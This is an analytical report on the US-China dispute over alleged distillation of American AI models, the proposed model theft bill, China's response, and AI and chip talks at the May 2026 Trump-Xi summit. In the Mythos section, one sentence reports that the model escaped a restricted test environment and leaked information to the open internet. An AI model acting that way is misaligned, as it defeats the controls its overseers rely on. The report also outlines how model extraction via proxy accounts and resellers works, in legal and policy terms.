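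The memo also names no company, although Anthropic had publicly named three in February. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that a public advisory from the FBI and two other agencies in September did name companies and gave more detail. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) warned that the accusation could complicate Trump's trip to Beijing, but none of the memo's four commitments refers to the summit. Kratsios instead tied the plan to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment." The memo therefore looks like a continuation of existing policy, though this does not show whether anyone considered the summit when choosing the date.

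### The model theft bill

Congress was working on penalties at the same time. On 15 April, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) with Moolenaar. Moolenaar's select committee held a hearing the next day on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to none, along with 21 other bills, most of them about export controls. Members were more divided over a bill to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, which passed by 36 to 8, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

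The model theft bill applies to "closed-source" models, whose owners keep the weights private and control access. In the text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

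- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using outputs to train other models.

Since one condition is enough, a foreign developer who used a real name and paid the full price could still commit an "attack" by breaking the terms of service. A breach of contract could become grounds for federal sanctions, and American AI companies would partly decide what counts as an attack because they write those terms. Officials could infer a developer's purpose from the volume and coordination of the queries, their focus on particular skills, or their timing relative to another model's development. Anthropic had pointed to the same signs in February.

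The bill also covers foreign resellers who knowingly provide accounts to get around a company's location restrictions. It exempts services that only help people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression. It also exempts developers who follow the owner's terms or have permission, and its opening section describes authorised training of this kind as a legitimate research method.

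| Step | Deadline after the bill becomes law | Required or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of who has carried out attacks or supplied the accounts, how they did it and which governments helped | 180 days | Required |
| Report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years, and public guidance on defences | 210 days | Required |
| Public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | None | Required |
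| Vote on adding attackers and resellers to the Entity List | 210 days | Vote required, but officials may decide against listing |
| Sanctions that freeze property and prohibit transactions | None | Optional |

The State Department would lead the assessment and publish the list. (A version Huizenga offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gives both jobs to the Commerce Department.) The assessment would have to estimate how many attacks there were in the previous two calendar years and what harm the successful ones did. This could fill a gap, because nearly all the public evidence so far has come from the companies that say they were the victims.

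The Entity List vote would cover only attacks that happen after the initial assessment is complete, so the campaigns Anthropic reported in February would not trigger it unless the labs continued them. If officials took the full 180 days for the assessment, only 30 days of new conduct would come before the voting deadline. The June version limits the vote in the same way. The sanctions power also covers past attacks, and the Commerce Department does not need the bill to put a company on the Entity List. The vote would extend to affiliates at least 50% owned by an attacker, the same threshold as in the affiliates rule that Washington had suspended at Busan.

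The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and affect "very few additional people and entities". Even a short list could matter a great deal if it included DeepSeek or Moonshot. The bill would also burden American companies, since cloud companies would have to screen their customers against the list and sanctions could disrupt firms that build on Chinese open-weight models. O'Brien gives the example of Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, which had recently acknowledged that its latest product was based on a Moonshot model.

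### The State Department cable

On 24 April the State Department sent a cable to American diplomatic and consular posts around the world. The department did not publish the cable, but Reuters saw a copy and reported its contents in *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek* (Satter, 2026). Diplomats were to speak to foreign officials about "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models." The purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to prepare for possible "follow-up and outreach".

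The department's warning to foreign governments named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which Kratsios had left out. It also repeated the memo's concession that the copies fall short of the originals. That concession had qualified the charge in the memo, but here it gave governments a reason not to buy the copies. A ministry choosing between a cheap Chinese model and an expensive American one would hear that the Chinese model was weaker than its scores suggested and less safe.

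One sentence dealt directly with China, stating that a separate "demarche request and message" had gone to Beijing "for raising with China." A demarche is a formal statement of concern that one government delivers to another through diplomats. The sentence probably means that Washington instructed its embassy in Beijing to approach the Chinese government. Just Security later wrote that the department had sent a formal message to Beijing, which leaves unclear whether the message went to the embassy or to the Chinese government.

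The cable proves that the State Department ordered a protest, but it does not show whether an American diplomat delivered one, what the diplomat said, which Chinese official heard it or how China answered. The department did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment. A diplomat probably delivered the protest, since embassies normally carry out such instructions, but with the president due in Beijing in three weeks, someone could have delayed it or toned it down.

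### China's answer

The Chinese embassy in Washington answered first. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, called the accusations "pure slander", according to The American Conservative, and told the Associated Press that China opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." Liu also said China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

In Beijing the next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry about the accusation. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the allegations groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry". He urged the United States to "respect facts, discard bias", stop its "containment" of Chinese science and technology, and choose exchanges and cooperation instead, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*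 (2026). The embassy gave Reuters a nearly identical statement that day, so both were probably working from an agreed text.

*China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, made the reply sound angrier than the ministry's own English transcript did. It quoted Guo as calling the claims "utterly groundless" and demanding an end to "technological coercion", where the transcript has "containment". These look like two translations of the same remarks rather than two positions.

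The reply was a flat denial with little detail. Neither Guo nor Liu addressed proxy accounts, resellers, or whether Chinese labs train on American models' answers. The memo made this easy because it described no specific company's conduct and presented no evidence. They announced no retaliation. Bloomberg next asked what two pandas bound for Atlanta meant for relations before the expected meeting between Xi and Trump. Guo called pandas "emissaries and bridges for friendship" and talked about conservation. He could have linked the accusation to the summit in either answer, but did not.

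DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters. DeepSeek had earlier denied intentionally training V3 on text generated by OpenAI's models, but that denial did not cover V4, which came out the same day as the cable.

### Could the measures deter anyone?

In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, a cybersecurity newsletter carried by Lawfare, Uren (2026) was "underwhelmed" by the US measures. Uren likened information sharing, coordination and best practices to the ineffective steps Washington had taken during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft, and called the demarche a "strongly worded letter". Uren thought the new measures were reasonable and would make some difference, but that AI matters so much to the Chinese labs that they would put everything into getting around them.

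Uren objected mainly that the memo did not mention stronger chip controls, which Uren considers the most effective tool the United States has. As evidence, Uren cited DeepSeek's V4, saying its release was late because DeepSeek had tried to train it on Huawei chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia's. Uren allowed that the coming summit might be a good political reason for the omission, since a quarrel over chips could upset the meeting.

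The V4 episode suggests that chips are a real constraint. But scarce chips also make it more attractive to buy answers from an American model, so tighter chip controls alone could lead to more distillation. Uren calls chip controls and defences against distillation complementary, which seems right, so chip controls would not have made the memo's weak defences less of a problem.

Just Security's article defends the vagueness that critics disliked. It argues that the aim is to change the labs' behaviour, and that "discretion is what generates leverage." A president who *may* impose sanctions can postpone them, offer to drop them if a lab stops, or use them in wider negotiations. If the law required sanctions, a lab would have less reason to stop, because it would face them anyway. In this view, the assessment and the public list come first because they identify the offenders and establish what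 they did, which gives Washington something specific to bargain over.

This is a sensible account of how sanctions can work, but it depends on the labs believing that Washington might act. In April they had little reason to believe that. The bill had cleared only a committee, Kratsios had promised only to explore taking action, and Trump had recently loosened the chip rules. Kyle Chan thought that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" with Xi before the visit. A president with discretion over sanctions can also trade the threat away for something else, such as soybean purchases or rare earths. Just Security's article partly concedes the point, saying that the new powers will deter nobody "until deployed or credibly threatened."

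The bargain would also be hard to police. Just Security calls for "verifiable commitments" from the labs, but the labs allegedly use resellers and false accounts to hide their identity. If the suspicious traffic ended, an American company could not easily tell whether the lab had stopped distilling its models or switched to a reseller that was harder to detect.

The H200 deal gave Washington one threat that might have worked, which was to put DeepSeek on the Entity List. Reuters had reported in January that DeepSeek was among the companies with preliminary Chinese approval to buy the chips, and a listing would probably have ended its chances of getting an American licence. This gives Just Security's argument some support, because the threat of losing American chips is stronger when Washington is otherwise willing to sell them. But in April Beijing was itself keeping the chips out, which weakened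 the threat.

On the evidence from April, Uren's argument was stronger. The measures could make distillation harder, but they gave Chinese labs little reason to fear punishment. In late July, more than two months after the summit, Kratsios and other officials together signalled that they planned to act against Chinese AI companies. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it "seems certain" some would be added to the Entity List.

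## What was expected of the summit on AI and technology

Forecasters at first expected the memo to sour Trump's visit. But by the time he left Washington on 12 May, American officials were talking mostly about the danger that powerful AI models would help hackers, and whether to set up a channel with Beijing to discuss it. They had become worried because of an American model called Mythos.

### Forecasts about the memo

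Axios warned on 23 April that the memo "could complicate" the trip. A Reuters report carried by Global News said the memo "promises to raise tensions" that the Busan truce had lowered, and that it raised questions about Nvidia's chip sales to China. Semafor called it "a serious escalation". On 25 April, The Vibes' *US escalates global campaign over alleged Chinese AI intellectual property breaches* (2026) said the visit "could test a fragile détente".

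Most of these forecasts are too vague to be easily proved wrong. Almost any summit tests a détente, and a trip that "could" become complicated may also go smoothly. Only Reuters made a definite prediction, that tension would increase.

By contrast, Kyle Chan's remark on 24 April that Trump might not want to rock the boat suggested that he would avoid upsetting Xi at the summit. Chan was discussing the prospects of the model theft bill in an Associated Press article published by Michigan Public, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026), but the same reluctance would probably apply to a meeting in person.

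No panelist mentioned the memo or distillation in *Previewing the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), the transcript of a briefing that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) held for journalists on 7 May. Scott Kennedy, who had just spent two and a half weeks in Beijing, summed up the American agenda as five Bs (Boeing, beef, beans, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment) and China's as three Ts (Taiwan, tariffs and technology). By technology he meant China's wish for fewer restrictions on its chip imports. He described the management of AI risks as a late addition that had become more important during the six-week delay.

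Kennedy's colleague Edgard Kagan, a former diplomat, gave practical reasons to expect that narrow disputes would not come up. Interpreters at these meetings usually wait for each speaker to finish, which halves the time for discussion. Kagan had never seen Xi look closely at notes, and Trump prides himself on not needing any. Kagan was answering a question about port fees, but the distillation dispute, which involves proxy accounts and model outputs, is at least as technical.

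The Council on Foreign Relations' *Different Objectives, Same Photo Op* said the White House probably wanted Chinese support for calming the war with Iran, large purchases of American goods, and a stable truce. It did not list an end to model copying among these aims. Ryan Hass, in Brookings' *What will happen when Trump meets Xi?* (2026), also predicted purchases and a Board of Trade, and thought the summit was more about avoiding a breakdown than achieving anything. Trump seemed to want to avoid a quarrel. On 4 May he said of the meeting, "I look forward to that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He Looks Forward to Xi Summit as Tensions Mount* (2026).

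The accusation persisted in Washington, however. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, told a Brookings audience shortly before the summit that China had been "caught red handed", according to MeriTalk.

### How Mythos changed the subject

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 16 days before the memo. The model was unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media software library, and that it escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic had not deliberately trained some of these abilities, which emerged as the model improved in general. The company decided against a public release and gave a limited version to selected partners.

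Until then the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on the National Security Council under Joe Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials had openly mocked it. Gewirtz thought they changed their minds directly because Mythos showed them that dangerous abilities already existed. On 8 May Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026) described an administration realising that it might need more guardrails, a loose term for shared limits or safety practices.

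The cyber threat from the American model Mythos was relevant to talks with China because Chinese labs were expected to build something similar fairly soon. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told CNBC that they might be only six to twelve months behind. If the United States kept such models away from criminals and China did not, the criminals could get them from China. If Washington made American labs submit their models for review before release, Chinese labs would catch up faster unless Beijing imposed a similar delay. Geopolitechs argues that both points gave American officials a reason to want China in whatever system they built.

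Mythos could also be a reason to crack down on copying. Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of the model theft bill, said that American models had "transformative cyber capabilities" and that it was critical to stop China from stealing them. People who agree with him will want to restrict China's access, but talks will appeal more to those who expect China to develop similar capabilities anyway. The officials preparing the summit were moving towards talks.

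Chinese opinion changed too, though less clearly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing just after the summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says China's official response was at first to treat Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. This gave way to a fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. The fear had some basis, because Anthropic had refused to give Beijing access to the model, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*. Chinese companies therefore could not use it to find flaws in their own systems first.

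Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had heard conflicting accounts from people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy. He told ChinaTalk that some officials regarded Mythos as "just a new cyber thing" that they could handle, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. Lee's account of a general shift towards concern may therefore be slightly oversimplified.

### The AI agenda before departure

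The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the talks would be regular meetings on models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. A hotline was also under discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the US side, and China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. According to Geopolitechs, China's foreign ministry said it had "no information available at this time" when asked about the report the next day.

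Accounts differ on who wanted the talks. Sheehan guessed that the Americans were pushing the subject, but said this was not based on inside information. A source briefed on China's outreach told Laurie Chen of Reuters that China had suggested a formal mechanism under Bessent and Liao. Chen's source is better evidence, at least on the format. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, says officials described quiet discussions before the visit and attributed them to alarm over Mythos in both capitals.

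Senior American officials told reporters on Sunday 10 May that the United States would voice concerns about AI, but they did not specify them, according to The Star. One official said the meeting was a chance to "open up a conversation" and see whether to establish "a channel of communication on AI matters" (Axios, *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). An official said the channel's form and "formality" were "yet to be determined" (Shapero and Nazzaro, *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up*, 2026).

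The unspecified concerns could have included distillation, but the officials did not mention it in their quoted remarks. Trump said he would remind Xi that the United States was leading in AI, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*.

Few people expected much from an AI channel between the two governments, partly because they had tried one before. At their only official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their industry. Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a former State Department official, told Axios that China had used the earlier meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States" and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. She would judge any new talks by whether China sent technical experts. The two governments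 did agree later in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Chen reported on 13 May that Trump would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi, which no president had done before. Chen also reported that two American officials thought substantive commitments were unlikely. Neither the US Treasury nor China's finance ministry specialises in AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggested a no-blame hotline for reporting suspected AI incidents. A military hotline already existed, but American officials complained that China often did not answer.

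Sheehan also had "very low expectations" for a hotline or a grand bargain. He preferred technical talks about how to test models for dangerous abilities, because Chinese labs did far less of this testing than American ones. But learning how to test for an ability can also help a developer build it, so an American official who believed the distillation charge would have good reason to worry about sharing such methods.

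Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) objected that officials were seeking a channel instead of addressing the underlying competition. That was a fair description of the plan, but a channel was one of the few things two rivals could set up in two days without either giving up an advantage.

### Manus, V4 and chipmaking tools

While officials planned the trip, both governments kept imposing new restrictions on each other's technology companies. Kennedy thought they were collecting things to bargain with. The Commerce Department had written to several chip-equipment companies, telling them to stop supplying the Chinese manufacturer Hua Hong and its subsidiary Huali. On 30 April the Federal Communications Commission tightened its rules on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested. China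 had issued new rules in April on supply chains and on foreign laws that reach into China, and had slowed some rare-earth licences.

In late April, China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, blocked Meta from buying Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus had begun in China and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, writes that officials reportedly reviewed the deal under rules on foreign investment, technology exports and cross-border data. They concluded that some of Manus's functions were sensitive technology that could not go abroad without prior approval. Manus had written its early code in Beijing and Wuhan, and Chinese regulators still had authority over the company after it moved to Singapore.

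Within about a week, Washington had accused Chinese labs of taking American AI and Beijing had stopped an American company from buying AI developed in China. Yingyi Ma, in the Brookings collection, called the two events "an opening chapter of an AI cold war". Ma thought the White House was focused on the wrong problem, because the founders and core teams of DeepSeek and Manus had trained entirely in China and a crackdown on copying would not remove the talent that built those companies. Ma expected the summit to offer little relief on that issue.

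Zhang notes that DeepSeek's V4, released the day after the memo, reportedly works closely with processors from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chip designers. The more effectively Chinese models run on Chinese chips, the less Washington can gain by offering or withholding Nvidia's. But DeepSeek reportedly failed to train V4 on Huawei chips, so the model did not show that China had ended its dependence on American ones. According to Geopolitechs, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged V4 to be about eight months behind the best American models.

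Beijing was more worried about chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would tighten controls on the most critical machines and press American allies to do the same, since Chinese factories could otherwise turn to suppliers in those countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the bill before the summit, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), and it appears to be the equipment bill that had divided the committee's members in April. Limits on equipment were already holding back Chinese chip production, and a shortage of computing power had forced many Chinese AI companies to ration access to their models.

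China protested against the bill, and three sources told Chen that it could come up at the summit. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group called this "a really crucial window" for Beijing to get the United States to commit to stopping it. Trump could not withdraw Congress's bill, but he could offer to withhold his administration's support, without which Kennedy thought such measures would not advance.

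China's criticism extended beyond one bill. In the week before the summit, the Communist Party's main journal accused the West of a "systematic ecosystem blockade" against Chinese AI. On 13 May the Chinese embassy in Washington posted on X four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, the two countries' political systems, and "China's Development Right". The last is broad enough to cover chip limits, the MATCH Act and the distillation charge, which China's foreign ministry had already called an attack on the country's progress in AI.

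This made it harder to separate AI safety from the rest of the dispute. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, told Reuters that China probably hoped Washington would distinguish "between AI governance and technological containment". Many American officials would answer that limiting China's access to chips and models is itself a safety measure. Ng thought this disagreement made it very difficult to find common ground.

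Forecasters disagreed about whether the leaders would bargain over technology. Zhang wrote on 12 May that the "most consequential bargaining" might concern chips, AI models, supply chains and standards rather than Taiwan or tariffs. The same day, Stratfor's *Trump-Xi Summit Likely To Preserve Trade Truce, Test Strategic Fault Lines* (2026) predicted a limited extension of the truce, with disputes over technology controls "largely unresolved". Jonathan Czin of Brookings gave a reason to expect the outcome Stratfor predicted. Because Trump had made clear that he wanted several meetings with Xi in 2026, Beijing could save its concessions for one closer to the American midterm elections, when Trump would value them more.

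### Whether the memo was meant to spoil the visit

As the summit ended on 15 May, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* reported that China hawks in the administration had worked for weeks to "undercut the case for rapprochement". Its examples were the Kratsios memo, sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that helped Iran, sanctions on Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, and charges against the mayor of Arcadia, California, for acting as an illegal Chinese agent. Prosecutors unsealed those charges 48 hours before Trump landed in Beijing.

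Administration officials differed in their approach. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April that he would rather talk to the Chinese than use "really hot rhetoric" and then do nothing, according to *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade* (Talcott, 2026). But Axios quoted no official and cited no document showing that Kratsios chose the date to damage the summit, and no such evidence has become public.

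The memo's timing has more ordinary explanations. The companies' complaints and the model theft bill had already brought the subject to Washington's attention, and Trump's trip to Beijing was originally scheduled to be over by then. But the new dates had been public for about four weeks, so Kratsios's office must have known that the accusation would come shortly before the visit. It may have thought this useful, or not cared. Kennedy's idea that both governments were gathering leverage fits the memo less well, because the memo imposed no penalty that Trump could offer to lift.

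### Who travelled

Kratsios went to Beijing with Trump. Chen named him as a delegation member, and LatestLY's *List of CEOs and US Executives Who Travelled With Donald Trump* (2026) lists him in the official party aboard Air Force One with Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Bessent joined them after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in South Korea. Trump probably would not have brought Kratsios if he had regarded his memo as sabotage. Kratsios could have pressed the distillation complaint in person, but as Trump's science adviser he was also an obvious choice for talks about an AI channel.

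On 11 May, the White House distributed a list of 16 business guests, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook. Axios noted that the list included no chief executives of leading AI companies, although Musk founded the AI developer xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not represented. Meta, which had just lost Manus, sent Dina Powell.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was not on the list. He boarded Air Force One during a refuelling stop in Anchorage, Alaska, according to the White House pool report cited in TRT World's *Trump heads to China with Musk, Nvidia's Huang, Apple's Cook* (2026). Chen took the presence of Huang and Kratsios as a sign that the leaders might have a more substantive conversation about AI and the H200. Before the trip, Chan had asked in Fox Business' *Trump readies for Beijing summit with Xi* whether Trump would see the chip as "a technology issue or a trade issue". Huang's inclusion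 alongside the heads of Boeing and Cargill suggested that Trump saw it as a trade issue.

Huang's late arrival, which looked like a sudden decision by Trump, may have been planned. According to Fudan University, Nvidia sources told the Chinese financial outlet Caixin that the company had arranged it two days earlier. That would have been about when the White House was handing out a list without his name.

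## What was said about AI, chips and copying on 14 and 15 May

Trump and Xi spent nearly nine hours together, according to an account by Foreign Minister Wang Yi that China's State Council published. They held formal talks for about two hours on the morning of Thursday 14 May, toured the Temple of Heaven and attended a state banquet that evening. On Friday they met privately and had lunch before Trump flew home. Reporters heard little beyond the opening remarks and the toasts, so most of what is known comes from official summaries and interviews with participants.

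The two governments' summaries of Thursday's talks contain almost nothing about technology. According to Associated Press coverage carried in WOKV's *The Latest* (2026), the White House's topics included economic cooperation, farm purchases, fentanyl and the Strait of Hormuz, while Xinhua's included Taiwan, trade, the Middle East, Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula. Williams and Badgi of CSIS noted that neither summary explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology.

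Chinese officials added little. At Thursday's foreign ministry briefing, Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", which would include "competition within proper limits". The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2026* (2026), doesn't mention AI, chips or copying. Rush Doshi, who staffed President Biden's meetings with Xi, suggested in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* that Beijing might treat later competitive steps as violations of the new understanding. He was referring to economic competition and Taiwan, but Beijing could make the same complaint about new chip controls or sanctions on Chinese AI labs.

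On Friday TV Asahi asked Guo whether the talks had produced any results on AI, and he answered that all parties should promote "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all." The New York Times asked whether the leaders had discussed export controls on semiconductors. Guo replied that China had made its "principled position" on American chip exports clear many times, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* (2026). He did not confirm or deny in either answer that the subject came up. That day Wang Yi listed areas for more exchanges, from military affairs to tourism. His list did not include AI, but Beijing announced an AI dialogue with Washington four days later.

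Most of the detail therefore comes from four Americans: Bessent, Rubio, Greer and Trump.

### A protocol and "standard guardrails"

Bessent gave the most definite account of the AI discussions. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he told Joe Kernen of CNBC (2026) in Beijing on Thursday. He said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that officials worried that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system.

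CNBC overstated Bessent's remarks when it reported that the two countries had "unveiled" a protocol, because he was describing something they were going to do. He did not say what the protocol would require or who would negotiate it. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, told Semafor that he was open to an AI channel but would need to see the details.

Bessent also attributed the talks to American strength, and doubted that there would be any if China were ahead. He told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the plan "and then roll those out to the world". That is rather different from Guo's formula about all parties developing AI jointly. Bessent may have been speaking mainly to an American audience, which would want to know why the administration was discussing AI with its main competitor.

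Trump was less sure than Bessent that anything would come of it. Bret Baier of Fox News interviewed him on Friday morning at the Four Seasons Hotel in Beijing. In Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), Baier asks whether the leaders had agreed on any guardrails. Trump replied that they had talked about it and that there "could be" some, but that it was hard to agree on limits while the two countries were competing. "It really doesn't work that way too much," he said, but added that he did want some guardrails. He also said that he and Xi had talked about the AI race the night before and that Xi "was very surprised at how well we have done", which no Chinese official has confirmed.

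Trump sounded more hopeful on the flight home. He told reporters that the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" and that they "probably will", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). When a reporter asked what kind, he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump said, "Could be, yeah."

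The two governments have accepted no standard guardrails apart from their 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's answers are good evidence that he and Xi discussed AI safety, since he said so both to Baier and on the plane, and Bessent had described similar discussions the day before. But the answers are weak evidence of what the two men said about it, because the reporter suggested the biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump did not say that Xi had mentioned any of them. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that the summit ended without a signed text, a schedule or a working group on AI.

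### Trump and Greer on chips

Greer, the trade representative, appeared to deny that chips were discussed at all. "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," he told Bloomberg TV, adding that they were not a major topic. Hunnicutt (2026), reporting for Reuters, took this as a sign that a breakthrough on H200 sales was still far away.

On the plane, a reporter asked Trump whether advanced chips such as the H200 had come up. He began, "It didn't come up," then praised Huang and the chip, said China needed it, and continued, "And so yeah, it came up." He said the Chinese had decided against buying because they would rather build chips themselves. He repeated that the H200 "did come up" and said "something could happen on that". Most reports quoted only the later part of the answer, which makes him sound more certain than he was.

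Greer and Trump could both have been right, because they were talking about different decisions. Only Washington can relax American export controls, but it had already agreed to license H200s. The remaining decision was whether Beijing would let its companies buy them. If Xi told Trump that Chinese companies should use Huawei's chips, the H200 would have come up without anyone discussing American controls. Greer made this distinction when he called the purchases "a sovereign decision for China". He thought the chips "could be helpful to them in the long run", according to ABS News Service's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

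Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) is timestamped 12:13 a.m. UTC on 15 May, which was 8:13 on Friday morning in Beijing. Greer therefore spoke before the leaders' second day of meetings, and his phrase "at the meeting" probably referred to Thursday's formal talks. Trump spoke after the visit and could have been including the banquet, Friday's private meeting or lunch.

Even if Greer's account is accurate, the H200 might have come up on Thursday. He said that "15 to 17" American chief executives at Trump's meeting with Xi had spoken about their companies' issues (Taipei Times, 2026). Huang was one of the executives in Beijing, and Nvidia's main issue in China was that its customers could not take delivery of the chip. Premier Li Qiang also met a group including Huang on the sidelines. The published accounts of both meetings contain only general remarks about friendship and the Chinese market.

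Rubio's account is harder to reconcile with Trump's. On Thursday, Tom Llamas asked him whether AI chips had come up in Trump's conversation with Xi. "No, we didn't get into the level of specificity," Rubio replied in NBC News' *Read the full transcript* (2026). Llamas had asked about chips in general, so the distinction between purchases and controls does not explain the discrepancy. Timing is again the most likely explanation. Rubio also said that arms sales to Taiwan "did not feature primarily" in that day's discussion, whereas Trump said on Friday that he and Xi had covered them "in great detail". Trump told Baier that they had talked about Taiwan all Thursday night, so chips could have come up then too. But Trump may also have exaggerated, or assumed that the H200 came up because Huang was there.

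Nobody has said who raised the H200, in what setting, or how Xi responded. Trump's remark that "we haven't budged" might mean that China asked for a better chip and he refused, but he broke off before finishing the thought. He gave no reason for his prediction that "something could happen".

Some analysts described Trump's answer as more specific than it was. Chris McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that, according to Trump, Xi had replied that he wanted to make his own chips. Doshi called this one of the most important points of the second day. But in the transcript Trump says only that "they" wanted to develop their own, without attributing the statement to Xi. Xi may well have said it, since Doshi recalled hearing something similar from him in meetings with Biden. Trump could also have been describing a policy that Lutnick had told the Senate about in April.

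### Licences for ten companies

The H200 seemed more central to the summit after Reuters reported on Thursday that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to The Next Web, so ten companies could buy 750,000, the same number of licensed chips that McGuire gave. He estimated that these would probably provide twice as much AI computing power as China could produce that year, and he was surprised that Beijing kept refusing them.

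It is unclear whether the licences were connected to the talks. One article in The Next Web put the approvals shortly before Thursday's meeting, while another, *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*, put them shortly afterwards. Licences issued after the meeting might look like a concession to Xi. But Huang had said in March that Nvidia already held licences for many Chinese customers, so at least some of them probably predated the visit. Bessent told CNBC that he knew nothing about the approvals and that the Commerce Department was responsible for them. None of the chips had reached the buyers by the end of the summit.

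### Why Beijing might not have pressed on export controls

Analysts had expected Chinese officials to complain about American chip controls, as they had for years. Citing Greer's remark, Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing. The controls push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, as Beijing wants, even if those suppliers' chips are worse for now.

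McGuire's account of the truce suggests another reason. He said the Trump administration had not updated its controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment since taking office, although the government had previously updated them every year. Beijing benefited from the freeze and could expect it to last at least until Xi's planned visit to Washington in September. Bringing up the controls with Trump might have drawn attention to rules that were already becoming less effective.

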